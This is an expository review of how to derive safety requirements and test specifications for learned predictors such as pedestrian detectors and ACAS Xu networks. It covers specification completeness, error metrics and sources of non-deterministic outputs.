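# Writing Safety Requirements and Test Specifications for Machine-Learning Predictors

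## Safety requirements, test cases and learned predictors

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system or component must do or avoid to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices derive these requirements by analyzing what could go wrong, assign them to components, and test each component against the requirements assigned to it. The tests come from a test specification, which consists of a set of test cases and a rule for passing. Each test case has a precondition, an input and an expected output.

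This sequence is routine for conventional software but harder for a learned component, a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. The core of the component is the predictor, a trained model that maps an input to an output, such as a camera image to the positions of the pedestrians in it. The component also includes the processing steps before and after the predictor. Nobody wrote down the rule the predictor follows, and for many inputs nobody can state a rule that gives the correct output.

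### From a hazard to a requirement

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built for a driving simulator and published with its safety documents. It is useful here because anyone can follow the whole chain from hazard to test in those documents. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and ordinary code computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian and some further checks agree, the car brakes at full power. SMIRK is a demonstrator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, so its error rates do not apply to real traffic.

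*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a hazard as an event or state of the system that can cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. The SMIRK team identified two hazards. The first is that the system misses a pedestrian and fails to brake, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The second, which the team calls ghost braking, is that the system brakes when it should not. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no means of counteracting it. Either hazard can occur without a broken part. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while the newer ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough.

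The system safety requirement follows from the hazards. SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues then split this into requirements on the component that recognises pedestrians. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. They also set numerical limits. For example, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

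All of this applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, for which engineers design a system. They can divide an ODD into smaller partial operational domains. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

### Testing a rule in ordinary code

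Suppose the braking system also had a rule for objects on a collision course. The system brakes automatically if the car's speed is at most 70 km/h and leaves the braking to the driver above that speed. A programmer can implement the rule with a single comparison, speed ≤ 70.

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2021) defines a low-level test case as one with concrete values for its preconditions, input data, expected results and postconditions. For the speed rule, the precondition is that the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, the input is a speed, and the expected output is "brake" or "do not brake". A test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed output is correct. Here the rule is the oracle, because anyone can use it to work out the correct output for any speed.

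That leaves the choice of speeds. The rule divides them into two ranges, and within each range the car should always do the same thing, so most speeds are not worth a test of their own. Programmers tend to make their mistakes at the edges. The usual technique is therefore boundary value analysis, which Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, set out step by step. If the system measures speed in whole kilometres per hour, the two-value version of the technique needs two test cases:

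- at 70 km/h, the expected output is "brake";
- at 71 km/h, the expected output is "do not brake".

If the programmer typed < instead of ≤, the test at 70 fails. If the programmer typed =, the tests at 70 and 71 both pass, although the car would brake only at exactly 70 km/h. The three-value version adds tests at 69 and 72, and the one at 69 exposes the fault. Hamburg and Roman analyse a similar comparison, a minimum length for a login name, and list ten ways of getting the operator wrong. Two test values detect eight of them, and four detect all ten. For a continuous quantity such as speed, the tester first has to choose a precision. At a precision of 0.1 km/h, the next value above 70.0 is 70.1.

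Four test cases are a reasonable test specification for this rule. They do not rule out a program that misbehaves only at 42 km/h, but such a program would need an extra line of code, which a colleague reviewing the code would find. The method needs so few test cases because speeds are ordered. If 30 and 60 km/h belong to the same range, every speed between them does too.

### Training a predictor

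No comparison of this kind separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, so developers collect examples instead. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that supervised learning starts with a set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label. It assumes that some unknown function f produced the labels. Training looks for a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far the estimate is from the truth, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. A single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers, so even a huge training set covers a tiny part of the possible inputs. The function h therefore has to generalise, which means working on inputs that were not among the examples.

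SMIRK's detector is a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. It outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box counts as a pedestrian if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold at 0.448 to keep false alarms on their development data to about one per thousand images. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed pedestrians.

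To find out how well a predictor generalises, developers keep some data out of training. Borg and colleagues split their data into a development set, a set for the developers' own tests, and a set for final verification by engineers who had not helped build the model. They also kept the simulator's human figures separate, so the woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker in the verification images do not appear in the training images.

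### Counting the errors

In each test image the simulator supplies the true position of the pedestrian, so the test oracle is a comparison of two boxes. The standard measure is intersection over union: the area that the true box and the predicted box share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The SMIRK team set the bar at 0.5, and three kinds of result follow:

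- a true positive is a predicted box that matches a pedestrian at 0.5 or better;
- a false positive is a predicted box that does not;
- a false negative is a pedestrian that the predictor fails to report.

True negatives matter in many other applications but have no useful meaning here, since every empty patch of every image would be one. Two ratios summarise the counts. Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the predictor found, TP / (TP + FN). Precision is the share of its reports that were right, TP / (TP + FP). The counts below come from the verification images of Borg and colleagues.

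| Verification images | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) | False negatives (FN) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,457 | 990 | 4,255 | 99.50% | 97.90% |
| Pedestrian partly outside the image | 866 | 22 | 165 | 97.52% | 84.00% |
| Within 80 m | 151,976 | 330 | 210 | 99.78% | 99.86% |
| Within 80 m, with anomaly detector | 149,214 | 23 | 2,972 | 99.98% | 98.05% |

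An average miss rate can hide poor performance on a small group. The detector misses about one pedestrian in fifty overall, but about one in six among those just entering or leaving the camera's field of view. This group is too small to change the overall rate much.

The last two rows show the effect of SMIRK's second trained model, an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike those in the training data. It is meant to prevent ghost braking, and within 80 metres it cuts false positives from 330 to 23. But it also rejects many images that contain real pedestrians, which raises the misses from 210 to 2,972. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the hazard of ghost braking compares with that of missing a pedestrian, which precision and recall don't measure.

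The error types also don't correspond exactly to the hazards. Borg and colleagues show two false positives in which the predicted box overlaps a real pedestrian, but with overlap scores of only 0.3 and 0.4. If the car were on a collision course with that person, braking would be the right response. This is one reason they test the whole system as well as the detector.

SMIRK's system tests use the same "Given", "When" and "Then" headings as the tests of the speed rule. In one test, a woman starts from the right-hand side of the road, 25 to 50 metres ahead of the car, and crosses at a right angle at 1 metre per second while the car approaches at 10 to 15 metres per second. The expected result is that SMIRK brakes. Varying the starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed gives 2,430 combinations, from which the team picked 25 that together cover every pair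 of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. That run still passed because the test required only that SMIRK brake.

### Complete and partial specifications

The difference between the speed rule and the pedestrian detector can be put exactly. Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair (pre, post). The condition pre picks out the legal inputs, and post relates an input to its output. A function F meets the specification if

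∀x: pre(x) ⇒ post(x, F(x)),

that is, if for every input x that satisfies pre, the input and its output together satisfy post. The specification is complete if it admits exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification must also admit at least one output for each legal input, but it may leave open which of several it should be.

The speed rule is complete because, when an object is on a collision course, it permits one output for any speed. That does not make it correct, since the rule would be just as complete with 50 in place of 70. The rule that every box a detector reports must lie inside the image applies to all images, including those not yet recorded, and a program can check it without knowing where the pedestrians are. But it is very partial, since a detector that never reports anything satisfies it. Salay and Czarnecki see no complete specification for "detect all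 pedestrians within 10 metres", because the full set of conditions for being a pedestrian is unclear.

Much of the later literature uses the language of contracts. A contract is a pair of assumptions and guarantees: whenever the assumptions hold, the output must satisfy the guarantees. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the formula, which he takes from earlier work with four co-authors:

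∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here I is the set of inputs, M the learned component, A the assumptions and G the guarantees. Logically, A and G are the pair (pre, post). In practice, the assumptions cover both the input and the component's surroundings, for example the ODD and the rest of the technical system, and the guarantees may allow a bounded error. The 0.5 threshold for box overlap is one such tolerance. Many slightly different boxes around the same pedestrian meet it, so a contract that uses it is a partial specification.

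Burton does not expect anyone to prove the formula for every possible input of a realistic system. He replaces it with a condition on probability,

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC,

in which inputs count according to how often they occur in the ODD, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the component keeps its guarantees. For complex systems such as automated driving, nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs, so any measured rate is an approximation.

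Whether a component meets an accuracy requirement can depend on how accuracy is calculated. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the component identify pedestrians within 80 metres "with an accuracy of 93%". Borg and colleagues report 96.1% for the detector alone, which they calculated by dividing the true positives by all images in that range, including those with no pedestrian. Dividing the same count by the number of pedestrians present gives the 99.86% in the table. Both figures meet the requirement, but a detector with a recall of 95% would have failed by the first calculation and passed by the second.

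## Why a safety requirement does not yield a complete test specification

A fixed procedure turned the speed rule into test cases, but the same procedure fails at every step when the tester starts from the requirement "detect every pedestrian in the vehicle's path".

### Trying to derive the test cases

The tester has to state what the detector should report for any image, and so needs a rule for what counts as a pedestrian. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. "Person" would include wheelchair users, but the dictionary defines it as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. The white paper points out that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but that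 it matters most where machine learning does well, because there the specification is about people and the data are pixels. Better wording may not help much, since Salay and Czarnecki cite psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples.

Even if the tester decides to count everyone who is not inside a vehicle, each test case still needs a concrete input. The image of a woman crossing the road 30 metres ahead changes with her coat, each step she takes and the cloud cover. If each of the numbers that make up a high-definition frame can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise, but nobody can list the rest.

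Images also lack the order that let the tester of the speed rule skip the values in between. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, not a photograph of something in between. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the safety of a trained component still depends on a similar assumption, that an input somewhere "between" the training examples should get an output "between" their labels. The report adds that some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption, and that its use of "interpolate" is informal.

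The precondition raises a different problem. For the speed rule it was a number from the radar, but for the detector it includes daylight, clear weather and a pedestrian the camera can see, and an image does not come with values for any of these. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driver assistance system meant only for motorways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the system has to judge light and fog by computer vision, which makes mistakes just as the pedestrian detector does. Some relevant facts are not in the image at all. A child behind a parked van may be in the vehicle's path, and under a literal reading of the requirement, the detector must detect the child.

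The limits of the precondition also determine whether a test result counts as a failure. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, ran a pedestrian braking system in a simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They count a failure against the system only if the scene lies within the admissible conditions. In their view, a failure in extreme fog shows that the limits of the domain were not specified carefully enough. They can sort failures this way because they set the fog level in the simulator, but someone still has to decide how much fog is extreme, and the requirement to "detect every pedestrian" doesn't specify that.

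Even if an image meets the precondition, its correct answer is agreed and the detector gets it right, the tester can't be certain that the detector will get the next image right. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes perturbations that are too small for people to see but fool a deep neural network. The network may also rely on something the tester never thought of. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. A tester who grouped the test images by animal would have put a dog on grass and a dog on snow in the same group, and a pass on the dog on grass would have been misleading about the dog on snow.

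In ordinary code, a colleague could have found the line that handles snow, but a detector with millions of parameters has no such line. Proof is not a general solution, since Mohseni and colleagues describe the formal verification of deep networks as NP-hard, which in practice means that the effort can grow very rapidly with network size. Some predictors can also give a different answer when run again on the same image.

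### The training set as a specification

The pairs of images and labels from which the predictor learned look like a specification. The National Academies committee calls these examples the component's specification. Delseny and colleagues regard the dataset as part of the specification and therefore want it to be as correct, consistent and complete as any other part.

A dataset cannot be a complete specification. The rule "speed ≤ 70" covers every speed, including untested ones, but a training set covers only the images in it. Salay and Czarnecki add that training is no substitute for verification. The algorithm has fitted the model to the training pairs, so the model is almost guaranteed to agree with them, and this agreement shows little about how it handles other images.

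The set may also be a poor sample. A sample is representative if it contains the important characteristics in roughly the same proportions as the population. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate this without knowing how the population is distributed. Here, the population is every scene the car will meet, including those years after training. Conditions also change. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital tends to make more errors at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

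Even a perfectly representative dataset would contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a rare group with little effect on that average. On the SMIRK verification images, a detector that missed every pedestrian partly outside the frame would lose only half a percentage point of recall. Developers should add more images of such cases, but this makes the dataset less representative and works only for dangers they have already thought of.

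### The 2018 analysis of ISO 26262

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much a missing specification costs. They worked with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, whose part on software lists 83 methods, from coding guidelines to integration tests. How strongly the standard recommends a method depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods remain applicable when something is missing, and calculated a score for each level a:

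S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The scores below are averages over the four levels.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
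| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the recommended methods remain usable, weighted by the strength of the recommendation. If a component has a specification but is opaque, nearly all the tests still work, but three quarters of the verification methods can no longer be used, including code inspections and walkthroughs.

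A neural network for detecting pedestrians lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but their table implies upper limits of 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, because a method that is useless when one of the two is missing will not become useful when both are missing. The scores depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and they weight each method by the standard's recommendation, which may have little to do with how many faults the method finds.

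These figures are out of date because ISO has since published a second edition of the standard. The draft that became ISO 21448 did not fill the gap. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it dealt with poor performance of the whole vehicle and set no requirements for developing the software.

Newer guidance in aviation has not removed the difficulty. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) discusses the concept paper on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2024. EASA wants developers to verify a trained model against its requirements and to give a numerical bound on how well it generalises, but concedes that the bounds known from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. A proposed new issue of the concept paper, still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote, keeps these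 objectives but renumbers them. Developers can verify a model only against requirements that are precise enough, and for perception these are still missing. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states that the safety of control systems based on learned perception is hard to analyse because specifications are lacking.

### Labels as an oracle for single cases

A practical tester may object that testing is possible without a complete specification. Almost anyone can point to the people in a photograph, and the resulting label provides the expected output needed to complete the test case.

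This is true, and it is why the testing score in the table is 0.52 and not zero. People don't need a written definition to notice that a detector has missed someone.

But a label applies only to its own image, and labellers do not always agree on it. Somebody still has to choose which images to label and decide when there are enough. For the speed rule, testers could work out from the rule itself that they should test at the boundary and stop after four values. No amount of labelling produces such a boundary for the detector. Testing on labelled images gives an error rate on a sample. Any safety argument for a pedestrian detector will rely heavily on that error rate, but how well it reflects the detector's error rate on the road depends on how the sample was chosen.

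### Networks that approximate a known table

Some neural networks have a complete specification. The best-known examples are the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn.

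The designers of this logic described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. They computed the best action for each state rather than training the logic on examples of good flying. The result is a table with a score for every advisory at each of 120 million grid points, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The table took up more than 2 GB, even after its designers had shrunk it by a factor of 180, and older aircraft computers need something under 120 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore replaced the table with neural networks, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

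Here the requirement does yield a complete test specification. Every grid point is an input, the table gives the expected output, and the list of test cases is long but finite. Christensen and colleagues ran the complete list for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They trained the networks on the whole table, since there were no unseen inputs to generalise to. They then tested each of the 40 horizontal networks at 53,792 points and each of the nine vertical networks at about four million. On average, the horizontal networks agreed with the table at 99.65% of the points and the vertical ones at 97.77%. They put the points with errors into a small lookup table, which the system checks before it runs the network. The combination, which they call a Safety Net, matches the original table at every grid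 point.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. A real encounter almost never falls exactly on one, so the system rounds to the nearest. For networks that accept any value between grid points, sampling does not guarantee correct behaviour at all of those values. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not prove such networks free of faulty behaviour.

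ACAS Xu shows that a neural network can have a complete specification, and that the lack of one is a feature of certain tasks, such as recognising people. ACAS Xu has one only because its function already existed as a table, which the network was trained to compress. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers program whatever they can acceptably program and keep machine learning for the rest. In this case a programmed version existed but did not fit into memory. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

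A complete specification also does not settle whether a predictor is safe. In one comparison by Julian and colleagues, a network trained with a specially designed loss function reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, so measured against the table it was wrong on up to one turn in ten. Yet the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the networks' smoothness, which evens out artefacts of the table's coarse grid.

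Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether aircraft following the system's advisories could get from a safe distance to a near-collision. They started from states in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and calculated backwards. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder flying in a straight line, but still found encounters that ended in a collision. Earlier proofs had mostly dealt with single outputs, for example that the network orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy every such property and still issue a sequence of advisories that leads to a crash.

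### Excluding only the hazardous outputs

Much ordinary software has no complete specification either. The specification for a program that sorts customers by surname may leave open which of two Smiths comes first, without causing any problem. A safety requirement arguably only has to exclude outputs that could lead to a hazard, rather than fix a single output for each input.

The argument calls for two notions of completeness. Completeness in the sense of Salay and Czarnecki, with exactly one output for each legal input, is completeness for function. A specification is complete for safety if none of the outputs it admits is hazardous:

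∀x, y: pre(x) ∧ post(x, y) ⇒ y ∉ H(x),

where H(x) is the set of outputs that would be hazardous for input x. A specification can have either property without the other. The speed rule with the wrong limit is complete for function and may be dangerous. A requirement to brake with any force within a certain range leaves the force open and may be perfectly safe.

A specification should aim to be complete with respect to safety, and ISO 26262 has never required more. Its software safety requirements cover only functions whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. If a detector reports an object's position and type, but only the position matters for safety, the safety requirements can omit the type.

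Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement that is hard to specify with a stronger one that they can specify precisely. Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers could do this with "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians, and engineers don't have to define "pedestrian". The stronger requirement is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

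This workaround mostly fails for SMIRK, because both missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing can kill. If missing a pedestrian were the only hazard, a detector that always reported one would be safe on every image, and the specification could simply require that. With both hazards, "pedestrian" is a hazardous answer on some images and "no pedestrian" on others, and sorting the images into these two groups requires the missing rule. Completeness for safety gives the developers some freedom in how closely a box must fit around a person, but it does not tell them whether an image contains a person.

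### Two reviews from 2025

The National Academies report and a survey from the University of York both accept that the specification will remain incomplete. The National Academies committee wants developers to focus on specifying the data. Developers would divide the operating domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios and set the amount of data, its variety and a target accuracy for each, so that training cannot trade accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. Such a catalogue would be hard to complete, since the committee also expects self-driving cars to meet new kinds of objects even inside their domain. The committee also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that their validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment.

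In the York survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call partial specification "a viable path forward". They say a full specification is impractical because learned components are non-deterministic. This is not the most convincing reason, because a detector that always gave the same answer to the same image would still have no rule for what a pedestrian is. They also acknowledge that it is hard to define when a partial specification is sufficient, and they rely on monitoring during operation to cover what it leaves out.

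## Why the same test can give different outputs

The speed rule gives the same answer at 70 km/h every time a tester runs it, but a learned component may give a different result when the tester repeats a test. Much of the literature attributes this to "non-determinism", a word that covers several causes. The scene may differ between two tests that have the same written description, or the sensor may add noise. The predictor may use random numbers, and the hardware may round its sums differently. The predictor may also have changed since the last test, because developers retrained it or because it keeps learning in use.

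### Changes in the scene and the sensor

No two runs on a test track are quite the same. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) warn that unpredictable disturbances may make experiments with the same car incomparable from one day to the next. Regulators therefore have to specify how much variation they allow. In a November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the US road safety agency NHTSA announced a proposal to clarify the permitted deviations in test speed. It also reported that cars of model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes a tenth of a second later stops almost three metres further on, so small differences between runs can change the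 result.

Simulators often fail to remove such differences. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, move at random even when the tester sets the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator. CARLA also doesn't record how many pedestrians it managed to place in the scene. Repeating the tests is slow, since the scenarios in that study took about 13 minutes on average and the longest over two hours.

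Timing is another cause. If an image reaches the detector a few milliseconds late, the car brakes slightly later, and the next image shows a slightly different scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) identifies such delays as one reason identical tests of a simulated robot can end differently.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, meaning their outcomes were not repeatable. The researchers discarded these tests from their dataset. Discarding them would be risky in a safety test, because the car may have little safety margin in a scene it only sometimes fails. Changing the simulator can also change the result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping model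 drove the same road in three simulators and failed in two.

Sensor noise can change a predictor's output by changing its input. Even two photographs of a motionless scene differ in many of their pixel values. A tester can check for this by saving one image and running the predictor on it several times. If the outputs now agree, the earlier variation came from the scene or the sensor. This method works for testing the predictor alone but not the whole car, because a recorded scene does not change when the car brakes.

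### Chance inside the predictor

Stochastic inference means computing a prediction in a way that involves chance. One example is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Developers normally disable it afterwards, but some keep it on and run the network several times on each image, because the spread of the outputs gives some indication of how uncertain the prediction is. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, a pedestrian who scored 0.43 in one run and 0.47 in the next would be missed in the first run and detected in the second.

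Language models are the more familiar case. They compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then usually pick one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that this process is random only as long as the state of the random number generator is left open. In simplified form, the output is

y = f(x, r),

where x is the input and r the state of the generator. If r is free, the same x can lead to many outputs. If the tester fixes r, along with the model, its settings and the numerical environment, the same x always leads to the same y.

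A fixed seed helps the tester find the cause of a failure. But it can give a misleading estimate of the error rate, because the tester sees only one of the outputs that the predictor could give for each input, and r will take other values in use. The tester should let r vary across runs and record its value each time, so that anyone can reproduce a failure.

### Rounding and batching

Outputs can vary even if the predictor uses no random numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A large neural network computes an enormous number of sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch size, which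 is the number of inputs the chip processes together.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four language models. In the main tests, the models always chose the most probable token, so there was no random sampling. The tests varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, in 12 combinations. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% under one combination, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. The model therefore chose a different word in each case, and the two answers diverged from there.

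With a 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. This was the most extreme result, and 9 points is fewer than three problems because the competition has only 30. On two larger tests, the same model's accuracy varied by one to two points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition disappeared.

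Unlike differences caused by sampling, these differences repeat exactly under the same conditions. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators. Repeating a run exactly, with the same batch on the same hardware, reproduced every image bit for bit. Generating an image in a batch with others usually changed it, even with the same prompt and seed. For Emu3.5, none of 100 images matched the version generated alone, but HiDream-O1 produced identical images alone and in a batch in two of the three number formats tested.

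Users of an online service cannot control the batch, because it depends on what other people are requesting at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers to the same request.

Object detectors have a similar problem. They usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector that gave different boxes for the same image on a CPU and on a GPU. The network's outputs hardly differed, but the CPU and GPU versions ordered the boxes differently before the clean-up, apparently because they broke ties differently. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position restored agreement.

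Rounding should change a pedestrian detector's answer only if a score is very close to the threshold. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that hardware had a negligible effect on language models' token probabilities near 0 and 1 but a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. If detectors behave similarly, SMIRK's threshold is in the sensitive range, though few pedestrians will get scores close enough to it for rounding to matter.

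A more practical risk is that developers test images in large batches on a data-centre GPU, while the car processes them one at a time on a different chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that repeated runs on a single device typically agree, but that different types of GPU may not compute in the same way. At least some of the tests should therefore run on the car's hardware.

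### A predictor that has changed

Training usually starts from random parameters, so retraining on the same data with another seed produces a different predictor. Conde and colleagues cite work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different model. Two versions with the same recall may miss different pedestrians. A test result therefore applies only to the set of parameters tested.

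If a component keeps learning in use, its parameters may change between any two tests. The provider of an online service may also replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns.

| Source of variation | What the tester can hold fixed | What the tester must record |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The scripted scenario, and in a simulator its version, timing and seed, where it respects them | Actual speeds, positions, light and weather |
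| Sensor noise | The input, by replaying saved data | The raw sensor data |
| Sampling in the predictor | The seed, or the most probable output in place of a random one | Seed, sampling settings and number of runs |
| Rounding and batching | Chip, software version, number format and batch size | All four of these |
| Retraining | The trained parameters | Version of the parameters, training data and training seed |
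| Learning during use | The parameters, by switching learning off | The parameters at the time of each test |

Incomplete records can make a result impossible to interpret. In three of the comparisons in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), the batch size was 1 in some runs and 32 in others, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they wanted to study, such as the type of GPU.

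### Whether a trained predictor is deterministic

Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, write that a trained component can produce different outputs in consecutive runs even if the inputs and preconditions stay the same. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a trained model as a fixed function that always gives the same response to the same input, so any wrong response will recur whenever that input is repeated.

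Pai's example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft. It is feed-forward, meaning information passes from input to output without loops, and it keeps no memory of earlier images. It doesn't sample, and it stops learning before deployment. A pedestrian detector that processes each image separately can have the same properties.

Marijan and Gotlieb give two reasons for their view. Their first reason is that machine-learning systems change as more data becomes available. This is true of systems that learn in use, but then the second run tests a different predictor. Their other reason is that such systems reason with probabilities, but that alone does not make an output random. A detector that gives a box a score of 0.7 computes the same score every time, and the threshold turns it into the same answer. Their view is right for a language model that samples its words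 or a detector with dropout left on, but wrong for machine learning in general.

Pai's view also holds only under certain conditions, because a real system runs the function on a chip. Conde and colleagues obtained exact repeats, which suggests that the outputs will agree if the hardware, software and batch are the same. Engineers can keep these the same more easily on an aircraft or in a car than in an online service. If a network has memory, such as one that follows a pedestrian across several images, they must also restore the memory to its original state before repeating a test.

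If the predictor is deterministic, its failure probability comes entirely from the inputs. Pai defines it as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting x, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The formula also works for stochastic inference if w(x) can be any number between 0 and 1, namely the probability of a wrong output on x.

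### Two predictors with the same error rate

Suppose model A fails every time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on each run, independently, whatever the input. Then w(x) is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest for A, and 0.01 on every input for B. Both models have an overall failure probability of 1%.

A test that runs each input once can't tell them apart. On 10,000 randomly chosen images, both models will fail about 100 times, and a larger set of images doesn't help. The difference shows only if the tester runs the same input again. The probability of k correct runs in a row on a random input is

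Σ (1 − w(x))ᵏ · P(x).

For A, the probability of getting an input right on all k runs is 0.99 for any k, because A always gets the same inputs right. For B it is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 0.904 for ten runs. Rerunning the failures shows the difference more clearly, since A will fail on all of them again and B will fail on about one in a hundred.

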